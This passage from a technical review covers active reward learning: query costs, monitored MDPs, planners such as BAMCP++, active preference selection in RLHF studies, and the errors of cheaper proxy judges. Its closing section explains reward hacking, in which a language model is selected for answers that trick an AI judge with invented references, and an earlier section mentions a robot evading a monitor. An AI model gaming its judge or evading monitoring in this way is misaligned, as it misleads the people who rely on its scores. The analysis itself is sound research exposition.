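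They compared this rule with a simpler approach, in which the agent queries the first N times it takes each action. The agent chooses N by simulating several values and keeping the best. The tests used k = 1, query costs of 1 and 10, and 4,096 episodes.

The results were mixed. On "long-Y", a path of length ten whose only choice comes near the end, the value-of-information rules did better because they did not ask about states the agent could not avoid. The simulation method did better on a 4 × 4 grid and on a chain of length ten with a reward only at the far end. On the chain, agents using the value-of-information rules earned more reward, but their extra queries cost more than the additional reward. They also made too few queries in the early episodes, when an answer could have helped for longest.

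An agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain when each query cost 10. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were optimistic. They tested only a few small tasks and warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation.

### Searching over possible futures

A separate budget for each action doesn't show how queries work together. Schulze and Evans instead adapted BAMCP, a planner that simulates whole sequences of actions, and let each simulated action come with or without a query. Before each real action, the planner repeats the following steps many times:

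1. It draws one possible MDP at random from the agent's current beliefs.
2. It simulates a future from the present state and records the sequence in a search tree. After a query, the tree branches according to the reward the agent sees.
3. At each point n in the tree, it picks the action a with the highest value of Q(n, a) + u · √(log N(n) / N(n, a)). Q is the average return from that action so far, N(n) is the number of simulations that have passed through this point and N(n, a) is the number that chose a there. The setting u controls how strongly the planner favours actions it has rarely tried.
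4. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point and finishes the simulation with a quick default policy. This part is called a *rollout*.
5. It adds up the rewards, subtracts the query costs and updates the averages along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens and plans again. This method finds the best policy given the agent's beliefs if it can run unlimited simulations. With a realistic number, an agent using plain BAMCP asks for feedback too rarely, as it did in the two-arm test, and a small example shows why.

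Suppose an agent chooses between two arms for 12 steps. Its Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives each arm a 50% chance of success, so one success raises an arm's estimate to 75% and one failure lowers it to 25%. A query on the first step costs 0.5. If the agent stays with that arm after a success and switches after a failure, it gains an average of 0.125 per step over the other 11 steps, or about 1.4 in total. If it chooses at random after the query, it gains nothing, and the query looks like a loss of 0.5.

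BAMCP's rollouts resemble the second case. The learner that chooses their actions trains only on real queries, so even if an arm gives a reward ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rollout is no more likely to choose it afterwards. This stops the planner from querying, which in turn leaves the learner without real queries to train on.

BAMCP++ avoids this circularity with *episodic rollouts*, in which each simulation trains its own copy of the learner. It also introduces *delayed tree expansion*, in which the planner collects several rollouts from a point at the edge of the tree before choosing between actions there, so that a few unlucky rollouts don't make it rule out a query too early.

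On longer tasks in the two-arm test, BAMCP++ mostly scored about as well as an agent that already knew the better arm but had the cost of three queries subtracted from its score. Plain BAMCP was unlikely to query even with 50 steps left.

This weakness also affects tasks where the agent doesn't have to ask for rewards. Schulze and Evans tested plain BAMCP on an existing task in which the agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead, and must go all the way round a loop to collect the larger reward. Its performance fell rapidly once the loop was longer than four steps, until it did no better than a simple trial-and-error learner. A long loop is worthwhile only if the agent keeps returning to it, and random rollouts rarely include those repeated trips.

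BAMCP++ also learned where to ask. On a Late Fork task with two unavoidable steps, its return was close to the best possible when it had more than 17 episodes. With 20 episodes, its probability of querying was zero at the unavoidable steps and positive at the fork.

### Where a simple rule wins

Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two rules for simple learners. The *first-N* rule queries each action the first N times the agent takes it in a given state. The other is a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. Each query cost 0.5. The table shows average returns on some of the tasks. The number after each fork's name sets its length.

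| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early Fork 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

On the random five-state, three-action MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more than first-N without asking more often, which suggests that it chose its questions better. Its advantage on the forks disappeared when the number of episodes rose from 30 to 50.

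The fork tasks give a reward of at most 1 per episode, so the maximum totals are 30 and 50. On Late Fork 4, first-N fell short of the maximum by 3.9 with 30 episodes and 3.7 with 50. Its query cost is mostly fixed and comes at the start, and a longer task gives the agent more time to benefit from the answers. BAMCP++ fell short by 1.8 with 30 episodes and 4.8 with 50. On Early Fork 5, its shortfall grew from 6.2 to 17.1. This task has ten states and lasts 250 steps over 50 episodes, so there are far more possible futures to search, but the planner still ran 200,000 simulations per step.

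The tasks were somewhat favorable to First-N. Every reward was a success or a failure, which limits how noisy it can be, and the best actions were rarely close in value. Schulze and Evans had also tuned N on random MDPs, and the same N happened to work well on the forks. If some rewards were 1,000 times as variable as others, a single N would be too small for some actions and larger than necessary for the rest.

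### When seeing a reward depends on the situation

So far, the agent has been able to see any reward by asking for it. In a monitored MDP, whether it sees a reward also depends on the state of the monitor that reports the rewards. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model, describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. The robot shouldn't conclude that spilling water is fine when the owner is out, or that breaking a sensor is a good way to avoid criticism.

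At each step, the agent chooses a task action and a monitor action. It then sees either the true reward for the task or a blank.

With the *Ask* monitor, the agent can request to see the reward at a cost of 0.2. If the request always works, this is ordinary active reinforcement learning with c = 0.2. In harder versions, a request succeeds only with probability ρ but always costs 0.2, so each reward the agent sees costs 0.2/ρ on average. At ρ = 5%, that is 4, which is four times the reward for reaching the goal in the usual test tasks. Other monitors take several steps to use. With the *Button* monitor, the agent has to walk to a switch, and then loses 0.2 per step while the monitor is on.

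Parisi and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid to show why an agent needs a sensible way to handle rewards it can't see. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and some squares carried a penalty of 10. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zeros crossed the penalty squares without asking for monitoring, and asked only when it was about to reach the goal. An agent that learned only from steps with visible rewards never learned to act without monitoring, so it asked on every step and lost reward each time.

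The successful agent kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each task action in each task state, and used that average whenever the real reward was hidden. The averages did not depend on whether the monitor was on, so the agent treated a penalty square as equally bad either way. It learned the best policy with both monitors. But when rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

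Parisi and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the best policy if the agent keeps exploring and three conditions hold: the agent can reach every state from every other state, it can see each reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never reports a false reward. The last condition fails if the monitor is a person who sometimes misjudges the robot's work.

The proof doesn't say how to explore efficiently. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never presses it and keeps collecting the nearer coin. The paper's algorithm, Directed-E², regularly sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, so the agent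 eventually presses the button. But it explores everything about equally, including parts of the task that could never matter.

### When nobody can ever see the reward

An agent can't learn a reward that is always hidden, however much it explores. Suppose an agent can turn right and meet a snake, go up and find gold, or turn left and get either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the result of turning left is always hidden, the agent can't know whether left is the best choice or one of the worst.

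In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues define a target for such cases. Among the MDPs that the agent cannot tell apart, they choose the one in which each permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, and aim for the best policy in that MDP. In the example, this *worst-case policy* takes the gold. If the agent can see every reward at least sometimes, the worst-case policy is the best policy in the actual MDP.

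The agent has to explore before it assumes the worst, or it would avoid rewards that it could have seen with more effort. The algorithm handles this as follows:

1. The agent estimates the task rewards, the monitor's rewards and where its actions lead. It adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as β/√n, where n is the number of relevant observations and β is a setting.
2. If it has never seen the reward for a task action, it assumes the lowest possible value.
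3. In most episodes, it follows the policy that looks best under these estimates.
4. In the remaining episodes, it mainly tries to see rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts in one situation, it takes the chance of seeing the reward there to be at most 1 − e^(−β/n), with a separate setting for β, and it prefers situations where this limit is high.

With β = 3, the limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on a hidden reward. In the practical version, the number of episodes used for observation grows only logarithmically.

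Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number is at most on the order of

S · A · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, counting the monitor's as well, H is the maximum length of an episode and ρ is now the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ falls from 100% to 5%, the limit becomes 20 times larger. They also show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The formula is little help in predicting how long training will take, though, because with γ = 0.99 the discount term alone multiplies the limit by 10 billion.

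In practice, the algorithm learned much faster than this. It beat Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps to learn the worst-case policy on a task where the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time.

None of the 48 benchmarks contained a permanently hidden reward, so Kazemipour and colleagues designed another task to test the worst-case assumption. Their agent learned to avoid the squares with hidden rewards, while Directed-E² kept visiting them. But all of those squares carried the lowest possible reward, so assuming the worst was bound to help.

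### Beyond small tables

Most of these methods store a separate estimate for every state and action, and Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm also counts how often each one occurs. This is impossible when an agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables with neural networks and trained a simulated robot to water eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The task has more than 10¹⁸ states. Each request to see a reward carried a penalty of 0.2, and the robot soon learned to water the plants without asking. But it had no rule for estimating the value of a query, and it explored by taking random actions.

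In another test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water plants almost equally well in both halves. An agent that strictly assumed the worst would have stayed out of the right half. The network did better because the plants looked the same on both sides.

The same ability led to mistakes when the right half also contained cacti, which the robot was penalised for watering. It had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different.

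Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried a more cautious method. They trained 500 networks to predict rewards. They then repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy according to whichever gave it the lowest score. For one type of unfamiliar plant, this reduced watering from about four times per episode to less than once, while the robot watered familiar plants somewhat more. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the unfamiliar plants need water, which the robot still can't find out.

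Wang applied neural networks to tasks where the agent must remember early clues about hidden facts. One agent bought audits of those facts during training, while others learned only from checks of the final outcome. When they spent about the same amount on evidence, the agent with audits had a regret of at most 0.07 on four corridor tasks, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the others. Checking every outcome cost five to six times as much and didn't help.

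Audits also reduced regret by about 0.2 when a language model chose the actions. In a grid world where the agent had to navigate as well as remember the clues, the agent with audits did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

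## How far can reward models and well-chosen questions cut the number of evaluations?

The plant-watering robot coped in the unmonitored half of its room because a neural network could predict the rewards there. A predictor like this that learns from people's judgements is called a *reward model*. It saves evaluations by applying each judgement to many situations that nobody has judged. An agent may save more by asking only the questions that improve the model most, but recent experiments give conflicting results on how much this helps.

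### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons. The usual way to turn these into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden reward r and assumes that a person's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's actual answers most probable. A small example shows how this works:

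1. Suppose a passenger cares only about how hard the car brakes. The reward for a stop is −w times its peak deceleration in m/s², and w is unknown.
2. The passenger compares ten pairs of stops. In each pair, one stop is harder than the other by 1 m/s², and the passenger prefers the gentler one eight times.
3. These answers are most probable if the formula gives 80%. So 1/(1 + e^(−w)) = 0.8, and w is ln 4, or about 1.39.
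4. The model can now score stops the passenger never felt. A stop at 2 m/s² scores −2.8 and one at 4 m/s² scores −5.5, so the passenger should prefer the gentler one 94% of the time.
5. It can also score whole drives. Three stops at 2 m/s² add up to −8.3, which beats two stops at 4 m/s² at −11.1.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the assumption that every extra unit of braking is equally unpleasant. If the passenger barely notices braking below 3 m/s² and hates any braking above it, the model will score many drives wrongly. Every reward model saves evaluations by relying on some assumption about how one situation resembles another.

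To build a reward model for a language model, developers usually copy the language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, that layer takes 4,096 numbers as input in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, whereas the braking example had one. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model may be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

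Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point or its unit. The zero point is arbitrary because adding 100 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. The unit is unclear because people differ in how consistently they answer. If a second passenger prefers the gentler stop 19 times out of 20, w comes out at 2.94, more than twice the first passenger's value. That passenger may dislike hard braking more, or may just have paid closer attention. An agent therefore can't subtract a query cost in pounds from a reward learned this way until somebody specifies how many pounds a unit of reward is worth.

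### Early results with robots and games

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot to grasp objects. They had no reliable way to measure success automatically, so an expert rated some of the robot's attempts and a reward model predicted the ratings of the others. The learned reward function also carried over to a similar task.

Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with neural networks in 2017. Besides the backflip, they trained agents on standard simulated-robot tasks with about 700 human comparisons per task, and on Atari games with about 5,500 per game. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents that saw the true reward at every step. On Atari, agents trained on human comparisons often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated comparisons, so an experiment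 with a simulated judge may understate how many answers people would have to give.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose their questions well, by training several reward models and asking about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing at random. They called the method a crude approximation and wrote that an agent should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information each would provide.

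### Which comparisons carry information

The question whose answer is hardest to predict is not always the best one to ask. In the braking example, if two stops are equally hard, the passenger is equally likely to pick either one, and the agent learns nothing about w from the answer.

In the Bradley–Terry model, one answer gives p(1 − p) · d² of information about w, where d is the difference in braking and p is the chance that the passenger prefers the gentler stop. A larger difference increases d² but makes the answer more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). With w at 1.39, the information is 0.16 for a difference of 1 m/s², 0.22 for 2 m/s² and only 0.06 for 4 m/s². The most informative difference is about 1.7 m/s², where the passenger prefers the gentler stop 92% of the time.

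The agent doesn't know w, so it has to estimate which questions are informative. One way is to keep several reward models that all fit the answers so far. Suppose it has two models and is considering two pairs of lane changes. For the first pair, one model gives the left-hand clip a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. For the second pair, both models give the left-hand clip 50%. The average prediction is 50% for each pair, but only the answer to the first can show which model is wrong.

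*Disagreement* rules pick the pair for which the models' predictions vary most. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model must say whether a comment is positive or negative. The paper's rule gives the lowest priority to comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the highest to comparing "positive" with "Neutral.", where a preference would be informative.

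*Information gain* measures the same idea in bits. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the uncertainty of the models' average prediction and subtracts the individual models' average uncertainty. This gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the first pair of lane changes and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the second.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) drops the subtraction to save computation and rates each pair by p(1 − p) alone, within a scheme that resembles a chess tournament. In its simulations, the task was to recover the hidden values of 100 items from noisy comparisons. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Since 100 items make 4,950 pairs, random pairing had to compare each pair more than three times on average.

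That is a large saving, but each item in the simulation had its own value, unrelated to the others. A reward model is useful because an answer about one item gives information about others. The shortcut also fails when people disagree. If half of all passengers like brisk driving and half hate it, their answers will split evenly however many the agent collects, and p(1 − p) will stay at its maximum. Under the full rule, the agent stops asking about brisk driving once its models agree that the split is even.

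### Learning the whole reward function or only the best behaviour

An agent can waste questions by making its predictions more accurate than it needs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) criticise common methods because they reduce uncertainty everywhere, even where the preferred answer is already clear. Suppose the agent estimates that one lane change beats another by 3, give or take 2, and that a second pair differs by 0.2, give or take 1. The first estimate has the larger margin of error, but the agent already knows which lane change is better. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the estimated difference from the margin of error, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so the agent asks about the second.

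They prove that this can save many answers. Their example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small difference ε and the rest with a clear difference of 1. A method that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs on the order of d/ε² answers to get every preference right, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

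Half of those 200 answers go to the one close pair, where a mistake would lose the agent only 0.1 each time it faced the choice. As with the two nearly equal treatments, an agent that pays for its answers should often leave such a pair unresolved. Zhao and Jun want to get these pairs right because they think a reward model should rank all the options, not just pick the best. This makes sense for a language model that improves gradually, since it will produce many mediocre answers along the way and its training depends on telling the better ones from the worse. But a car that chooses between three fixed routes only needs to find the best one.

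In a 2015 follow-up to their grasping work, Daniel and colleagues proposed a rule that reflects the agent's aim more directly. Their robot estimates how much each possible rating would change its policy and asks for the one with the largest expected effect. It therefore skips ratings that would improve the reward model without changing the policy, although a large change in policy doesn't always bring a large gain in reward.

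### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on comparisons between pairs of its own answers. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000.

A reward model, rather than a person, made these comparisons and scored the final results. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a large model so that its preferences would be more complex than anything Gemma could represent, as human preferences may be. But the reward model's simulated answers were drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the method also assumes when it learns from them, and real people may not follow that formula as closely.

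The tenfold figure also combines several improvements:

- In the standard *offline* method, all the comparisons are between answers from the original model. The new method updates both Gemma and its reward model after every 64 comparisons, so the judge always sees recent answers.
- Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse partway through training. Adding a small positive number to each training signal prevented this.
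- For each prompt, Gemma writes 16 answers. A set of 100 small networks predicts which answer in each pair would win, and the judge compares the pair on which their predictions vary most.

Only the last of these concerns the choice of question. Asghari and colleagues isolated its effect by running a version that updates just as often but picks two of the 16 answers at random. Choosing the pair by disagreement did better, but they show the difference only as a curve on a graph. The tenfold figure instead compares the complete method with offline training.

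Even when the questions are chosen at random, the reward model supplies most of the pairs of answers used to train Gemma. For every 64 comparisons the judge makes, this version updates Gemma on about 256 pairs, of which the judge has seen only a quarter. Each of the other pairs consists of the answers that the reward model rates highest and lowest.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion offline ones. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extrapolated both, extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons they collected. For the saving to grow from tenfold to 1,000-fold, each doubling of the new method's data would have to match multiplying the offline data by about 4.5. The experiment doesn't test whether the saving continues to grow this way.

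Using human judges would also slow training, because each round of comparisons has to finish before the next begins. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 comparisons take more than 300 rounds. If people took an hour to complete each round, training would last at least 13 days. An offline developer, by contrast, can send out all 200,000 questions at once.

### Active against random selection

Two other studies from 2026 compare active and random selection more directly, and they seem to contradict each other. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and tested several rules for choosing which two answers to compare. An AI judge scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average won. The researchers then used the comparisons to fine-tune a language model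 with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

The table shows the improvement over the starting model on each set of benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as meaningful.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
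| InfoMax: the most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS: a large gap, with some randomness | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| MaxMin: the best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small model's answers | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two rules that favor large gaps in quality did much better than random selection. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones. The paper bases its claim of matching earlier methods with one-sixth of the data on this result. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the full set collected without active selection.

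More than half of DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection in fine-tuning came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model judges the answers. DeltaUCB did no better than random selection on following precise instructions.

DeltaQwen, in the last row, uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This gave the best fine-tuned model in the table, which weakens the case for choosing questions carefully. But it also gave by far the worst reward model, and it did much less well with two other fine-tuning methods. It also needs a stronger model that already does the task well, so it doesn't help when people want an agent to do something new.

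*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came to a much less favourable conclusion. Its experiments used DPO to fine-tune four small language models on comparisons of their own latest answers, with the same number of labels for active and random selection. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers for which the model's own probabilities imply the largest difference in reward.

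Active selection rarely did better than random selection. In harmlessness tests judged by a strong reward model, three language models trained with random selection beat their starting versions in 77%, 61% and 74% of comparisons, against 73%, 62% and 73% with active selection. When GPT-5-mini was the judge, the win rates were 86% with random selection and 79% with active selection for one model, and 85% and 66% for another.

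Active selection did seem to protect fragile models. When Gemma-2B, one of the smallest models, was trained on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell on average by about 10 percentage points with one of two other judges and 12 with the other, but it hardly changed with active selection. However, there were only three runs of each kind, and the random runs varied enormously, so a collapse in one run could account for much of the difference.

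Oh and colleagues also object that active selection took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of questions and updates compared with 9. The extra time matters if the judge is a cheap AI model, but much less if the judge is a person. If the computer costs $4 an hour, the extra time adds 19 cents per round, which is more than a quick comparison of two video clips costs but negligible beside a lawyer's $200 verdict.

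### Why the studies disagree

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reward model trained on human feedback | Large language model | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Source of answers | The model in training | 30 different models | The model in training |
| Active rule | Greatest disagreement | Largest plausible gap | Uncertain prompts, then largest gap |
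| Main comparison | Offline training | Random and other rules | Random selection |
| Result | Over 10 times fewer labels | Up to 6 times fewer labels | Little or no gain |

Different baselines explain part of the conflict. Oh and colleagues used frequent updates with random selection too, and such updates account for some of the tenfold saving at Google DeepMind. Their results therefore don't contradict that figure, but they cast doubt on how much of the saving comes from choosing questions.

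The benefit of choosing questions carefully also depends on which models write the answers. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a rule can select pairs with a large gap in quality, while a random pair may contain two answers of similar quality. When one small model writes all the answers, their quality varies less. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers are so informative that a random sample is good enough.

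A third difference is what the comparisons are for. In Melikidze and colleagues' results, asking about the most uncertain pair was no worse than random selection for training a reward model but clearly worse for fine-tuning with DPO. Uncertain pairs often contain two good answers, and a language model learns little from being pushed towards one of them. DPO trains the language model on the same pairs that the judge compares, so a question that is good for measuring preferences can be bad for training. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then also updating the language model on the pairs with the largest predicted gap.

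This explanation fits all three sets of results, but no experiment here tests it directly. Oh and colleagues tried only one active rule, on models with at most seven billion parameters. Their rule relied on the language model's own probabilities, while Asghari and colleagues used 100 networks to estimate uncertainty. Either difference might explain why only one team benefited from active selection.

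The three studies show how to get more from judges' answers, but all of their judges were AIs, whose answers cost the least. The case for active selection is stronger with expert judges, because each answer it saves would have cost more, but experts may also find the most informative pairs harder to judge and answer them less reliably.

### How many evaluations a tenfold gain would save

If each answer became ten times as informative, it would be worth gathering more information in total, so an agent shouldn't necessarily ask only a tenth as many questions.

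Tucker and colleagues' fixed-number rule gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the earlier example with a query cost of 1, the agent requests 292 evaluations and its total cost is at most 877. If each new answer is as informative as ten old ones, the same information costs a tenth as much. Under the rule, the agent then requests the equivalent of 1,357 old answers, which takes about 136 new ones. This cuts the number of evaluations by about half and lowers the limit on total cost from 877 to 407.

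A developer who only wants to match an existing model can take the full saving. Buying 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 saves $10,800 if each costs 6 cents, and $1.8 million if each costs $10.

### Asking for more than one comparison

Agents can also get more information from people by changing the form of the question. If a passenger watches clips of four lane changes and ranks them, the ranking gives the agent all six pairwise comparisons. Asking about each pair separately would mean showing 12 clips.

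Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured how much longer people take to answer longer questions. Picking the most positive word from a list and labelling it as positive or negative took about 4.0 seconds plus 0.6 seconds for each word in the list. Ranking a whole list and marking where the positive words end took about 4.4 seconds for each word. They did not time people labelling single words, but estimated that this would take about 4.4 seconds.

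They then simulated annotators, using existing human ratings of the words, to see how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the total time.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
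| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling but takes only 42% less time, and picking one word out of four is slightly faster than ranking. An agent would choose ranking to minimize the number of questions, but if it pays by the hour, it should be nearly indifferent between ranking and picking.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the most expected information per second. When people picked from a list of words, the best length was three, because picking from ten gave more information per answer but less per second. When people ranked the words, longer lists were better up to ten words, the longest length considered, and the recommended question reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

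A ranking of ten words takes about 44 seconds, however, and the simulated annotators never got tired or careless. The best choice also depends on the interface. With different assumed answering times, the best question was a choice between two words. The task was to classify words, so the figures may not apply to judging an agent's behaviour. Watching video clips takes much longer than reading words, which should favour rankings, because the person has to watch each clip only once.

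### Choosing between kinds of question

An agent doesn't have to stick to one kind of question. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, lets a program choose between a plain comparison and an *indifference question*, which asks how much one feature would have to change before two options were equally good. For example, a passenger might be asked which of two routes is better, or how many minutes longer the smoother route could take before they would rather have the bumpy one. The program estimates the information it would gain from each kind, divides by the cost and picks the higher figure. It should ask the indifference question only if

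information from indifference question / information from comparison > cost of indifference question / cost of comparison

Burnat set the cost ratio at 1.15 because an earlier study of 83 roofing professionals found that indifference questions took only about 15% more time and effort. The program could also spend its budget on testing new designs, and each test cost five times as much as a comparison.

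With simulated decision-makers, the program asked indifference questions 20% of the time on an easy design problem and 35% of the time on the hardest. On the hardest problem, its final choice fell short of the best design by 2.8 on average, compared with 3.8 to 3.9 for the alternatives. But the advantage may be luck, because the test had only five runs and results varied by about 1 to 1.5 between them.

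When both kinds of question cost the same, the program still chose the indifference question only 23% of the time on the easy problem, so by its own estimates the richer question was usually less informative. In a separate experiment on the same problem, the share was 62%, so the best mix depends heavily on the set-up. That experiment also made each indifference question cost more than the last, to imitate fatigue. With the strongest simulated fatigue, the program asked 70 questions in total instead of 159 and spent more of its budget on testing designs.

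Indifference questions also help an agent that pays for feedback. If the feature that changes is money, the answer shows how much the person would pay for a better outcome, which ordinary comparisons leave out. For example, if a passenger would pay £2 to avoid one hard stop, the agent can compare that amount with the cost of asking.

### Choosing whom to ask

Some people's answers are also more informative than others'. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models that give each rater a reliability β, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. If one option's reward is 0.5 higher, a rater with β = 1 prefers it 62% of the time and a rater with β = 2 prefers it 73%.

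For close calls, the information in an answer grows with the square of β, so the second rater is worth up to four times the price of the first. By the same arithmetic, a $200 verdict from a lawyer is a better buy than $200 worth of six-cent answers only if the lawyer's β is about 60 times as high. The lawyer meets that standard on a contract clause that a layperson can't judge at all, because the layperson's β is then zero and no number of six-cent answers can replace the lawyer's.

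## When can a cheaper judge replace the person?

A language model can read a contract for a small fraction of the $200 the lawyer charges, but whether its verdict is good enough depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes. A *proxy* is anything an agent uses in place of the evaluation that matters. Reward models, AI judges and programs that check answers are all proxies, and each costs money to use and has some error.

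### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a passenger would, on average, rate a gentle drive 7.0 and a brisk drive 6.5. The agent instead asks an AI judge whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. An unbiased judge gets both averages right. A biased one gives too much weight to a short journey, so it adds a point to every brisk drive. The table shows how often each judge would pick the gentle drive.

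| Ratings of each drive | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

Averaging removes the random variation but leaves the extra point in place, so asking more often makes the biased judge more reliably wrong. If b is the bias, σ the standard deviation and n the number of independent ratings, the expected squared error of the average is

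b² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose a person's rating costs $1 and has no bias, an AI rating costs 1 cent and has a bias of half a point, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For $1, the agent can buy one human rating with an expected squared error of 1, or 100 AI ratings whose average has an error of 0.26. For $10, the human error falls to 0.1, while the AI error is still about 0.25. Above about $4, human ratings give the lower error. The agent could also buy a few human ratings to measure the AI's bias and then subtract it, but this works only if the bias is about the same everywhere.

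Repeated answers from one AI model are far from independent. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), GPT-4 labelled each text at least five times, with some randomness, and about 85% of the labels were the same every time. If one of those labels is wrong, another attempt will probably be wrong too.

### Training against a proxy

Training can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question and submits the one that an AI judge scores highest. Ordinary answers are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10, and the judge scores them perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 is worthless and still scores 11 because it contains a trick, such as an impressive list of invented references.

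| Answers to choose from | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

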